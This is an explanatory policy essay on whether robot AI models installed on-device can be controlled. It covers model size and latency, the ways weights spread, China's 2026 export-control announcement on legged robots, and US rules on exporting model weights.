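# Controlling the Spread of Robot AI Models That Ship Inside the Machine

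## Why robot models are shipped inside the machine

Robot foundation models are large machine-learning models that control robots' movements. Manufacturers increasingly install the model on a computer in the robot's body instead of running it in a data centre, so a customer who buys the robot also gets a copy of the model. Governments, manufacturers and researchers disagree about whether anyone can still control where that copy goes and what people use it for. The main proposals for controlling it are export licences, rules about which robots may enter a market, and cryptographic locks on the device.

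The G2, an industrial robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, is one such machine. AgiBot chose the Jetson Thor, a computer that NVIDIA makes for robots, as its main processor. In AGIBOT's *Comprehensive Performance Upgrade*, the company promises that the new computer will run more complex models on board, rely less on cloud services and keep the robot stable "in low-bandwidth or offline environments". AgiBot began selling in Europe in February 2026 and showed the G2 in Munich, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot sets foot in Europe, showcasing full robotics portfolio in Munich* (2026). Suppose a factory in Bavaria buys a G2 and never connects it to a network. If the robot still handles parts, then the model, the code that runs it and the computer all came with it. The factory needs nothing more from AgiBot to keep the robot working, and AgiBot cannot monitor it or switch it off remotely.

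The factory holds a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Roboticists call this kind of model a policy, because it turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The most general policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output motor commands. Each policy controls an embodiment, a particular robot body with its own joints and sensors. To fit a policy to a new body or task, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset.

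### From camera image to motor command

π0 ("pi-zero"), a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, shows how the process works. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, analysed it for a robot with two arms and three cameras.

A cycle begins when the cameras send their pictures. The robot's main processor scales each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, adds the instruction and the current joint positions, and passes everything to the graphics processor. A vision encoder running there converts each picture into 256 tokens, the units of data that a language model works on. Three pictures make 768 tokens, and a short instruction adds about 32. The language model processes all 800 in a single pass. A separate action part uses the result to plan the next 50 actions, starting from a rough guess and refining it in ten steps. Each action consists of 14 numbers,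 one for every direction in which the two arms can move, so one cycle yields 700 numbers. Software converts these into the units the joint controllers use, and the controllers drive the motors while the cameras take new pictures.

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed this path on real hardware for 18 published models. In most of them, generating the actions took the largest share of the time. Speed depended mainly on how many steps a model must run one after another to produce its plan, and the number of parameters (another word for weights) explained little of the difference between models.

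### The size and speed of π0

π0 has about 400 million parameters in its vision encoder, 2 billion in its language model and 300 million in its action part. Stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, these 2.7 billion parameters take up about 5.4 GB. The file on a robot is somewhat larger because this count leaves out the vocabulary table that converts words into numbers.

An ordinary USB stick can hold a file of that size. Gigabit Ethernet transfers it in 43 seconds, and a 4G phone connection takes about 38 minutes at the upload speed of 19 megabits per second that Jiang and colleagues assume. Storing the weights at 4 bits shrinks the file to roughly a quarter, and Xu and colleagues found that two models of similar size still generated much the same actions at that precision. The copy can also run on a computer outside the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculate that an RTX 4090, a graphics card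 for gaming PCs, runs π0 faster than a Jetson Thor does. However, if the maker has encrypted the weights or locked the computer, the robot's owner may be unable to read the copy they have.

Control depends on how long each cycle takes. Jiang and colleagues calculated this with VLA-Perf, a tool they released in February 2026. For each operation in the model, VLA-Perf takes the longer of two times, the time to do the arithmetic and the time to move data to and from memory, and adds up the results. On a Jetson Thor this gives 6.06 milliseconds for vision, 20.30 for the language model and 26.20 for the action part, for a total of 52.57 milliseconds, or 19 cycles per second. The action part is the smallest of the three but takes the longest, because the chip has to fetch its weights from memory again in each of the ten refinement steps. Reading about 0.6 GB ten times at the Thor's 270 GB per second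 takes about 22 milliseconds by itself.

VLA-Perf calculates a best case. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran π0 on an actual Jetson Thor and measured 246 milliseconds, or about four cycles per second. Better software can recover much of the loss. Xu and colleagues cut the time for π0.5, the successor to π0, from 318 to 44 milliseconds on the same computer, but they used 4-bit weights and a plan of only 10 actions.

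Even four cycles per second can be enough to keep an arm moving, because each cycle of π0 produces a plan of 50 actions. In LIBERO, a widely used simulated test for robot models, the controller executes 20 actions per second, so one plan lasts two and a half seconds. But while the robot carries out the plan, it is acting on an old picture. If a person reaches into the workspace half a second into the plan, a robot that carries out all 50 actions will not react for another two seconds. A faster model lets the robot drop the rest of the plan and make a new one from a fresh picture, which is why developers care about the difference between 4 and 19 cycles per second.

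The same need for speed limits how large an on-board model can be. A Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory, enough for far bigger models than π0. But Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version of π0 with 9.1 billion parameters would run at only 3.9 cycles per second on it, and one with 16.7 billion at only 2.1. Developers who want a robot to react quickly therefore keep its model small, which also makes the model easy to copy.

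### Delay, lost connections and split designs

A server is usually faster than the robot's own computer, even after network delay, so speed alone does not explain why manufacturers put the model on the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated the following times for π0 on a Jetson Thor and on a B100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Time per cycle | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
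| Jetson Thor in the robot | none | 52.6 ms | 19.0 |
| B100 server near the robot | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 |
| B100 server near the robot | 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 |
| B100 server near the robot | 4G | 73.0 ms | 13.7 |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273.4 ms | 3.7 |

Running the model on the robot's own computer is faster only when the alternative is a slow mobile connection or a distant data centre. It also drains the battery. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that it shortens a robot's operating time by up to about 45%, and favours a nearby server shared by several robots.

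These figures assume that the connection holds. If it drops, a robot that depends on a server can only finish its last plan, at most two and a half seconds of movement in the example above, before it has to stop. Xu and colleagues give unreliable wireless as one reason for moving models onto robots, and restrictions on customers sending camera images to an outside server as another. Hardware is also now good enough to run at least small models on the robot. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge*, ran a compact VLA entirely offline at 6.6 cycles per second on the Jetson Orin, the generation before the Thor. They tested whether the model was fast enough, but not how well a robot would perform its tasks with it.

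Running the model on a server keeps the weights from the buyer only if the maker, or a cloud company working for it, operates the server. The buyer then receives only motor commands. If a factory installs its own server beside the production line, the weights are in its building, just as they would be if the robot carried them.

Some robots split the work with a server. Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, describes general-purpose robots as stacks of models, with slow reasoning at the top and fast control below, and notes that the upper layers tolerate more delay. But Jiang and colleagues found that a simple division, with π0's language model on a server and its action part on the robot, was slower in most cases than running everything on board. The robot has to download the language model's intermediate results in every cycle, which takes 258 milliseconds over 5G.

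Designs that work better avoid the wait. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a large planning model runs only in the cloud, while a small vision encoder and an action module on the robot combine the newest image with the last guidance received, however old. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) alternates calls to a remote VLA with predictions from a tiny local model with 7.4 million parameters, which takes 20.7 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano.

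The design determines how much of the model a buyer receives. Cao and colleagues' local model would take up about 15 MB at 16 bits, while the multi-billion-parameter VLA would stay on the server, so someone who took the robot apart would find very little of the model. However, the robot would lose most of its abilities wherever the network failed, and customers in places with poor networks have the best reason to want an on-board model.

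### Gemini Robotics On-Device 2

Some developers build a model to run on the robot but still restrict who can have it. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the laboratory's most efficient VLA, for robots that have to work without an internet connection or network delays.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA based on Gemma, Google's family of models for local devices. The VLA takes text, images and numerical readings of the robot's own joints, and outputs movements as numbers. Google DeepMind intends it for robots with two arms and reports that developers can adapt it to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples. According to the card, the model generalises poorly to tasks far from its training data and has trouble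 with robots that have many joints. Google DeepMind evaluated it mainly on standing robots, so the card does not cover the risks of robots that move around.

On-Device 2 is a closed model. Google DeepMind distributes it only to "trusted testers", who have to apply, as it did with the first On-Device model in June 2025. The reasoning model from the same launch, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes and directs the VLA that carries them out. By contrast with On-Device 2, developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, an online service, and its weights stay with Google.

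A tester who runs On-Device 2 on a robot has the model's weights on that robot, in whatever protected form Google supplies them. Keeping the weights secret then depends on the tester's good faith and the strength of the protection. Google can vet a few dozen partners, but it could not vet the buyers of a mass-market robot as carefully, so secrecy would depend much more on the technical protection.

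### How a model spreads

A robot model can reach a new holder in six ways.

| Route | How it happens | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale | The maker sells a robot with the model installed | A working robot and the copy inside it |
| Resale | A buyer passes the robot on | The same, without any vetting by the maker |
| Publication | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | The file itself, ready to copy and fine-tune |
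| Theft from the developer | An intruder or an employee takes files from the developer's own systems | The file, and possibly training code and larger models that no robot carries |
| Extraction | Someone who has the robot recovers the weights from its computer | The file for the model on that robot |
| Imitation | Someone records the model's inputs and outputs and trains a new model on them, a method called distillation | A new model that behaves similarly and contains none of the original weights |

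Lawful sales are already a large business. Overseas customers brought in nearly 20% of AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026, twice the previous year's share, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. But robots are not always sold with a model, as two Chinese exporters described in Gasgoo's *China’s Humanoid Robots Go Global* (2026) show. AI² Robotics supplies robots and its own model, AlphaBrain, to a South Korean motor manufacturer. Kepler sells humanoid bodies and parts to a European robotics firm, which adds its own software. A rule on robots would cover both deals, but a rule on model weights would not cover Kepler's.

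Publishing a model makes it available without the machine. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a humanoid for university laboratories that combines a body from the Chinese company Unitree, a Jetson Thor and NVIDIA's openly published GR00T models. Buying this robot gives a laboratory no more access to GR00T than downloading the models would.

Export controls, firmware locks and attestation would interrupt different routes by which models spread. An export control requires government permission before someone sends a listed item abroad or, in some legal systems, discloses it to a foreigner. It targets sale and resale across borders, but a rule that lists the weights could also cover publishing them or sending them as files. It relies on people applying for licences and on officials catching those who do not.

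A firmware lock restricts how a robot can be used after it leaves the maker. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. The maker can write it so that the robot won't run unapproved software, or stops working in a forbidden country or for an unregistered owner. The lock is meant to prevent misuse and unauthorised resale of the robot. It can't restrict the use of model weights that someone has already copied to another computer, because that computer doesn't run the maker's firmware.

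Attestation would make it harder to move the weights in the first place. The robot's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and a remote server releases the key to the encrypted weights only if that software is on an approved list. This is meant to stop an owner who has tampered with the robot from extracting the weights. It does not prevent theft from the developer, which bypasses the robot. Imitation is harder still for any of these measures to catch, because the imitator works from recordings of the robot in use and never accesses the weights.

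Proposals for governing these models fall into five positions. Supporters of export licensing want governments to control the robot as a product, so that a capable machine needs a permit before it leaves the country. Others want to control the weights themselves, whether they travel inside a robot, on a disk or over a network. Supporters of market access controls want the importing country to decide which robots, firmware and updates to admit. The US Federal Communications Commission took this approach in July 2026 when it barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, as AP reported in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Supporters of device locks want makers to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware with approved software. Sceptics expect weights shipped to thousands of customers to leak despite any licence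 or lock, and they want policy to assume this.

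## The case for licensing the export of robots

Supporters of export licensing argue first that a robot is easier to stop at the border than a file. A model's weights can be sent abroad over a network within minutes, but an industrial robot dog weighs tens of kilograms and ships as freight, so customs officers can hold the crate until the exporter explains what is in it.

Robots are also few enough to count. Manufacturers shipped nearly 35,000 four-legged robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (易, 2026). About 40% of them, or roughly 14,000, were for industrial use. Four Chinese companies made 76.3% of the total, so a licensing office in Beijing would have few applicants.

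The supporters' other premise is that a policy does little without a capable body. π0's output is useful only to someone with two suitable robot arms, and good bodies are hard to get. In April 2026 a San Francisco investor went to Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, with a list of humanoids and parts that friends at American robot companies wanted. *科学家都爱用中国机器人，为何让美国坐立不安？* (返朴, 2026) uses this story to illustrate that the United States has leading AI models and chips but struggles to obtain cheap, usable robot bodies.

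The same story is also a warning for customs officers, because the investor's smaller parts flew home in a suitcase. Hardware designs spread too. After researchers at MIT published the design of a small robot dog, the Mini Cheetah, similar motor units appeared on Chinese shopping sites in less than six months. Unlike copies of a file, though, each unit had to be manufactured and shipped.

How much a licence on robot bodies achieves depends on what the buyer lacks. Chinese companies shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, but the industry's weakness is the robots' "brains", according to 科技日报's *中国机器人出海，热潮之下有隐忧* (2026). A humanoid trained thoroughly in a fixed setting succeeds at its task almost every time, but its success rate drops sharply when the objects or surroundings change. A buyer who already owns such robots mainly needs a better model, which a licence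 on bodies does not restrict.

A licence on the whole robot also covers the copy of the AI model inside it, at least at the moment of sale. The legal scholars 陈 and 王 (2026), in *前瞻性布局，让机器人产业合规出海*, stress that an exported robot is both a physical device and a set of algorithms that run on their own, so they call for finer export rules. Licensing also gives the government a say before the robot leaves the country, while the exporter still needs its approval. Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, the end user of a listed item must promise not to change its use or pass it on without permission, so a licence can also restrict resale.

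### What Announcement No. 63 covers

China has now put this position into law. On 30 November 2026 its Ministry of Commerce and customs administration published Announcement No. 63 (商务部, 2026). From 29 December, exporters need a licence to send abroad certain legged robots, some of their joints, and software and technology for legged robots. The announcement adds these items to China's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the codes for the new entries, as on Western lists, B stands for equipment, D for software and E for technology.

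Entry 2B905.a covers complete machines. It defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves using one or more legs, and sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and for wheel-legged robots, which combine legs with wheels. A robot that meets any one of the seven conditions requires a licence.

| Condition | Robot on feet | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more at rated load with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | the same |
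| Temperature | works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | the same |
| Communications | radio or satellite | the same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) and Stan's *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (2026) both give the weight condition as 80 kg with the battery. The Chinese text adds "at rated load", which seems to include the payload in the total. On that reading, a 60 kg robot dog rated to carry 40 kg counts as 100 kg and needs a licence.

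The word "radio" poses a similar problem. The Chinese word, 电台, normally means a radio set or station of the kind that soldiers and emergency crews use, and a Chinese engineer would call Wi-Fi something else. If customs officers applied the word to Wi-Fi, almost every robot dog on sale would need a licence. Tian Feng, a technology commentator quoted in 东方财富网's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026), expects no effect on light consumer models, which makes sense only if 电台 excludes Wi-Fi.

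Entry 2B905.b covers integrated joints, modules that combine a motor, gearbox, position sensor and driver. A joint needs a licence if its maker specially designed it for a controlled robot and it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A joint that produces 220 newton-metres therefore needs a licence only if it weighs less than 2.2 kg. The official text requires both thresholds, although 东方财富网 presents them as alternatives.

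A note to the entry excludes one- and two-legged robots, whatever their weight or speed, unless they can be joined into a machine that the entry covers. Without that condition, an exporter could ship a four-legged robot as two bipeds and have the customer join them. The entry also covers legged robots that can be separated into robots it controls.

Exporters who need no licence must still write "not a controlled item" on the customs declaration and list the robot's actual figures if those figures are close to a threshold. The announcement does not define how close. Customs officers who doubt a declaration will query it and hold the goods until they have an answer. Some of the paperwork was already in place. In April 2026 the customs administration added two fields for restricted goods to its export form, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). China also gave "intelligent bionic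 robots" their own code in its 2026 tariff, according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025).

### Beijing's reasons and the market's reaction

In a statement the same evening, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) said the listed items could serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls would help China meet its non-proliferation obligations. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) translates the key phrase as "clear dual-use attributes". The ministry promised to approve applications that meet the requirements and said it had given advance notice to the governments with which it holds export-control talks.

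Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained why the export controls cover robot dogs in *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (万, 2026). He said they can cross sand, rubble and snow that stop wheels and tracks, and that they run faster and jump higher than people. A robot dog that can carry an inspection arm can also carry a gun or a bomb, and large numbers of cheap ones could mount more complex attacks. Gao defended the controls on parts by arguing that a buyer with good enough joints can assemble a good enough robot. AP attributes the exemption of finished humanoids to their limited military potential, and quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who thinks China wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries.

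Shares in Unitree, which sells more four-legged robots than any other company, closed 8.04% down on 1 December as investors reacted to the export controls. The company earned 732 million yuan abroad in 2025, or 43.65% of its main revenue, and told reporters that it was still assessing the effect of the controls, according to 蓝鲸财经's *部分腿式机器人实施出口管制，宇树科技：正在评估影响，视情况披露* (2026). But most of what Unitree sells is either humanoid or small. *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (吕, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that industrial robot dogs bring in about 10% of Unitree's 2026 revenue, including sales within China.

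易 argues that smaller companies have more reason to worry. Among four-legged robots for industrial use, Unitree ranks only fourth, behind the leaders 智元酷拓 (Zhiyuan Kutuo) and Deep Robotics. Deep Robotics sold 681 of its X-series robots in 2025 at an average of 287,500 yuan, which brought in more than half its revenue. Its overseas revenue grew by about 500% that year. UBTech, which makes humanoids, said it expected no direct impact.

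### Whether the software and technology entries reach the model

UBTech's confidence may be premature, because the exemption for two-legged robots applies only to the machines. Entries 2D905 and 2E905 cover software and technology specially designed for "all types of legged robots", and the announcement's definition of legged robots includes humanoids.

The software entry has four items: robot operating systems, simulation systems, platforms that coordinate a robot with local servers and the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology entry has ten:

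- the design of robot arms
- dexterous hands
- intelligent flexible joints
- multimodal sensors
- the fusion of data from different senses
- motion and operation control
- task decision-making
- interaction between people and robots
- positioning and navigation
- the coordination of robots in swarms

Gao told 万 that the controls apply to software and technology above a certain level of capability, but neither entry specifies that level. Read literally, the entries require a licence for a toy humanoid's operating system as well as a military robot dog's.

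"All types" is ambiguous. It could mean software for any type of legged robot, or only software that works on every type. Stan and 吕 read it in the broad sense. The narrow reading would oddly exempt an operating system for one model of robot dog while requiring a licence for a more adaptable one.

Neither entry names trained weights. The best argument for including them is that the technology entry lists functions without limiting the form in which an exporter supplies them. "Motion and operation control" fairly describes what a VLA does, and a larger model that plans the steps of a job for the VLA comes close to task decision-making. The Export Control Law also counts technical documents and other data relating to a listed item as part of that item, so an exporter could not object that weights are merely data.

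On the other side, export-control lawyers usually take "technology" to mean the knowledge that people need to develop, produce or use something, such as drawings and training recipes. Weights are closer to software, because a computer runs them. But the software entry lists the simulators and training systems that produce a policy, not the policy itself. If officials had wanted to control weights, they could have added a line. The text does not settle the matter, so the ministry could still treat a dedicated control model as technology, and an exporter would be unwise to send one abroad without asking.

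Whether an export needs a licence also depends on which item applies. The announcement exempts motion and operation control technology for basic research, so a Chinese laboratory could send a walking policy to a foreign university for that purpose without a licence. Task decision-making has no exemption, and the same laboratory might need a licence for a model that also decides what the robot should do next.

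The model also has to be "specially designed" for legged robots. A walking policy trained in simulation on the joints and masses of one robot dog clearly meets that condition. A VLA trained on fixed arms, wheeled robots and humanoids together is much harder to describe that way. Under US export rules, software generally does not count as specially designed if its developer intended it for both listed and unlisted products. Announcement No. 63 does not define the term, so the ministry decides.

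Fine-tuning makes the distinction easy to get around. A developer who adapts a general VLA to a humanoid arguably produces a model specially designed for a legged robot, and would need a licence to export it. But the developer could instead export the general model and let the customer adapt it abroad, which takes little data for a model like On-Device 2. Under this reading, the entry would cover narrow models more easily than general ones, although the general ones can do more.

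It is also unclear whether the copy of the operating system already installed on a humanoid needs its own licence. If it does, exempting the body achieves almost nothing, because the robot cannot run without that software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists, has general notes that exempt the minimum software and technology a buyer needs to operate a lawfully exported item. Announcement No. 63 has no such note. 易 advises humanoid makers to assess the machine and its software separately. An update that the maker sends later would be harder to defend as part of the machine, and it would never pass through a port.

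### Three robots under the Chinese and Western rules

The Unitree B2 is an industrial robot dog of about 60 kg. Unitree advertises a running speed of more than 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h), which is above the 20 km/h threshold and enough by itself for the B2 to qualify. The advertised jump of 1.6 metres would also be enough, as would the weight if the payload counts. 吕 also considers the B2 a probable case, but cautions that the answer depends on the configuration, the rated load and the authorities' finding.

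Unitree's G1 is a humanoid of about 35 kg. Because it has two legs, its speed and weight do not affect whether it meets the definition. AgiBot's G2, the two-armed machine in the Bavarian factory, falls outside the definition because it moves on wheels, not legs.

| Robot | Licence for the machine? | Licence for separately exported software or technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree B2, four legs | Yes, on speed alone | Yes, if it is of a listed kind and specially designed for legged robots |
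| Unitree G1, two legs | No, unless it can be joined into a controlled robot | The same as for the B2 |
| AgiBot G2, two arms on wheels | No | No, unless AgiBot designed it for legged robots |

These results reflect military concern about mobility and have little to do with how capable the on-board model is. A robot dog can patrol a fence with a small walking policy and a human operator. A robot with two arms and hands has far more use for a VLA, yet both of the two-armed robots here can leave China without a licence for the body.

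The main Western entry for robots, 2B007 on the US Commerce Control List, would not cover any of the three. The US list follows the Wassenaar list, and China does not belong to Wassenaar. The entry covers robots specially designed to meet safety standards for places with explosive munitions, to withstand more than 5,000 grays of radiation, or to work above 30,000 metres. It defines a robot as a programmable mechanism for handling objects, so a B2 without an arm would probably not count as one. Wassenaar's munitions list separately covers robots specially designed for military use, which excludes all three.

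The entry once included an item for robots that could analyse a three-dimensional scene in real time, the only item that described a robot's perception. The member states have deleted it. The United States can still require a licence based on the buyer or the destination, whatever the robot's specifications.

### Robots built just below a threshold

Manufacturers can design products to fall just below any published threshold. When the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in October 2022, NVIDIA released the A800, a version of an existing chip with a slower connection to other chips, to stay under the limit. If the limits for robot dogs were 20 km/h and 30 cm, for example, a manufacturer could sell one that runs at 19 km/h and climbs 29 cm.

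Supporters of the Chinese rule can reply that such a robot has to stay under seven limits at once. 易 points out that industrial customers pay for several of the features the rule limits. Mines and fire brigades, for example, want long range and heat tolerance. A robot that stays under every threshold is less useful to a mine, and also to an army. Because exporters must declare near-threshold figures, officials will see if many exports start to cluster at 19 km/h, and they can then lower the limit. Within a year, the United States closed the gap that had allowed A800 exports. Chinese law also requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or should know, that they may endanger national security.

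The reply is convincing for features built into the hardware, such as the weight of the frame or the strength of the legs. It is weaker for speed, because a buyer may be able to remove a cap that the maker set in firmware. It is weaker still for communications, because a buyer can strap a radio to the robot's back. The announcement sets no rule on whether officials should judge a robot as sold or as its owner could easily modify it.

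### The cost to exporters

Licensing also reduces sales. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide, and time spent on some special reviews does not count towards that limit. The licence is free, but 易 expects companies to spend more on staff, on checking customers and dealers, and on stock that waits for a decision. A power company that buys inspection robots also wants to know that spare parts will arrive. Established companies can absorb these expenses and delays more easily than a start-up that has just found its first foreign dealers. The new rule comes four months after the United States restricted new foreign-made robots, so the same exporters face barriers both at home and in the United States.

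Beijing responds that it will approve legitimate sales, and Unitree's figures suggest that most of its business will need no approval. Deep Robotics faces a proportionally greater risk because it depends on expensive industrial machines, but overseas customers provided only 18.12% of its revenue in 2025, according to 东方财富网. Nobody can yet say how long decisions will take in practice or how many applications the ministry will refuse.

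If customers bought elsewhere, lost sales would matter for security as well as profits. 易 names Boston Dynamics in the United States and ANYbotics in Switzerland as likely to gain from Chinese delays. An army that wants a few dozen robot dogs can already buy them from a foreign supplier, and a Chinese licensing requirement will not stop it. But Chinese companies account for more than 90% of worldwide shipments, so they are the obvious source for anyone who wants thousands of cheap ones. A licensing office is most likely to notice an order of that size.

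## The case for treating the weights themselves as the controlled item

A licence on robot bodies does little to stop a buyer who already owns the robots and lacks only a good model. One file of about 5 GB could improve every compatible robot in that buyer's warehouse. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, whereas each additional body costs nearly as much to build as the first. Supporters of controlling the weights conclude that most of a robot's value and danger lies in its model, and they want the law to apply to the model wherever it goes.

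Revelli's *Every connected robot is a dual-use device* supplies a premise for this view: export-control law judges an item by what it can do, whatever its owner intends, and what a robot can do depends on how someone can reprogram it without changing any parts. The same arm might pack boxes with one set of weights and load shells with another. Revelli runs Volta, which makes lawn robots, and recommends Western models and chips, which would help Volta sell its products. But the point about reprogramming also applies to Western robots.

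### Where weights fit in the US rules

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, divide items into commodities, software and technology. The category affects what counts as an export. If a company in Boston shows listed technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

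| Category | Example in a robot | Is showing it to a foreign employee in the US an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity | An arm, a joint, the on-board computer | No, unless inspecting it reveals technology |
| Software | The control program, a simulator | Only if the employee sees the source code |
| Technology | Drawings of a joint, a recipe for training the policy | Yes |

Weights do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. A computer runs them, as it runs a compiled program, but nobody wrote them and they contain no source code. They are also information that a robot needs in order to work, which seems closer to technology. If BIS listed a robot model as compiled software, the Indian engineer could work on it freely, but listing it as technology might mean the company needed a licence before the engineer opened the file.

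The US regulations have an exception like Wassenaar's for software that leaves the country inside a machine, as long as the software is compiled and is the minimum needed to operate a lawfully exported item. The programs that drive a robot's motors clearly qualify. A VLA is a harder case, because the arm would still move without it but would be less useful. An exporter could argue that a general-purpose robot doesn't operate in the way its buyer needs without the model, but BIS could reasonably answer that the "minimum" doesn't include everything the buyer needs.

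US rules can also apply to robots made elsewhere. Suppose a German company sells a robot for $100,000 and loads it with American software worth $20,000 that would need a licence if sent alone. The regulations call such software "bundled" if it travels with the robot and the maker has configured it for that robot. For most destinations, US rules apply to the robot only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, so the company could ship this one, at 20%, to India without a US licence. For a few countries, including Iran, the limit is 10% and the company would need a licence. If it later sent the same software separately, these limits would not apply, because American software on its own always falls under the rules. The calculation also depends on the price assigned to the software, and a maker who gives the model away with the robot has an incentive to set that price low.

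The US foreign direct product rules can cover a foreign-made item that contains nothing American. In certain cases, they apply if the maker used listed American technology or software, or a plant built with them. BIS has used these rules mainly for chips.

Published material falls outside the regulations. Technology or software counts as published once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for example by downloading it from a public website. The exclusion exists partly to protect free speech, and US courts have in some cases extended that protection to encryption code. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 in February 2025, so a company that ships a robot with an unmodified copy needs no US licence for the weights. If the company fine-tunes π0 on its own data and keeps the new weights private, the exclusion does not cover them.

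### Image-analysis software in 2020

In January 2020 BIS introduced a control on software for analysing satellite and aerial images, and defined that software entirely by its function. The software had to be specially designed for training a deep neural network to recognise objects in such images, and had to do four things:

- let a user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
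- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find the object in new images

BIS put the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

The definition was precise enough for companies to tell whether it applied to them, but it was also easy to avoid. A program without a graphical interface met only three of the four conditions and needed no licence. The entry also didn't cover a finished network sent without the training program. A similar rule for robot models would control the training program but not the finished network, which is what the buyer wants.

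### Entry 4E091 and the 10²⁶ threshold

In its last week, the Biden administration listed model weights as a separate controlled item. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the new entry, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was about twice the computing used to train the most advanced model of the time. The letter E classifies the entry as technology.

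Exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presumptively refuse one if the recipient, or its parent company, had its headquarters outside a group of 19 countries (the United States and close partners) that included Germany but not Poland. Companies from the group could receive weights without a licence, but the exporter first had to make sure that they would be stored in a facility with prescribed physical, computer and staff security. No other licence exception applied, including the one for software needed to operate a machine. If the weights in a robot had met the threshold, a US maker would therefore have needed a licence to sell the robot to a Polish factory, even if the robot's body needed none. The maker could have sold it to a German factory without a licence, but only after making sure that the shop floor met security standards that BIS wrote with data centres in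 mind.

The entry also addressed several possible loopholes. According to Perkins Coie, it covered weights trained abroad if the developer used US-controlled advanced chips. It covered a closed model built on an open one if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The rule waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the 19 countries.

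BIS exempted open weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. BIS was conceding that requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if an equally good model is free to download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The administration objected to the paperwork and to how the framework ranked friendly countries, but it complained mostly about chips. Nobody applied for a licence under a rule in force, so 4E091 provides no evidence on whether exporters would have obeyed it or whether BIS could have caught those who did not.

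### The June 2026 letters on Mythos and Fable

Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than its predecessor. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The letter meant Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to press reports, another US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws.

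The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), but an official confirmed to the press that Commerce had sent it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

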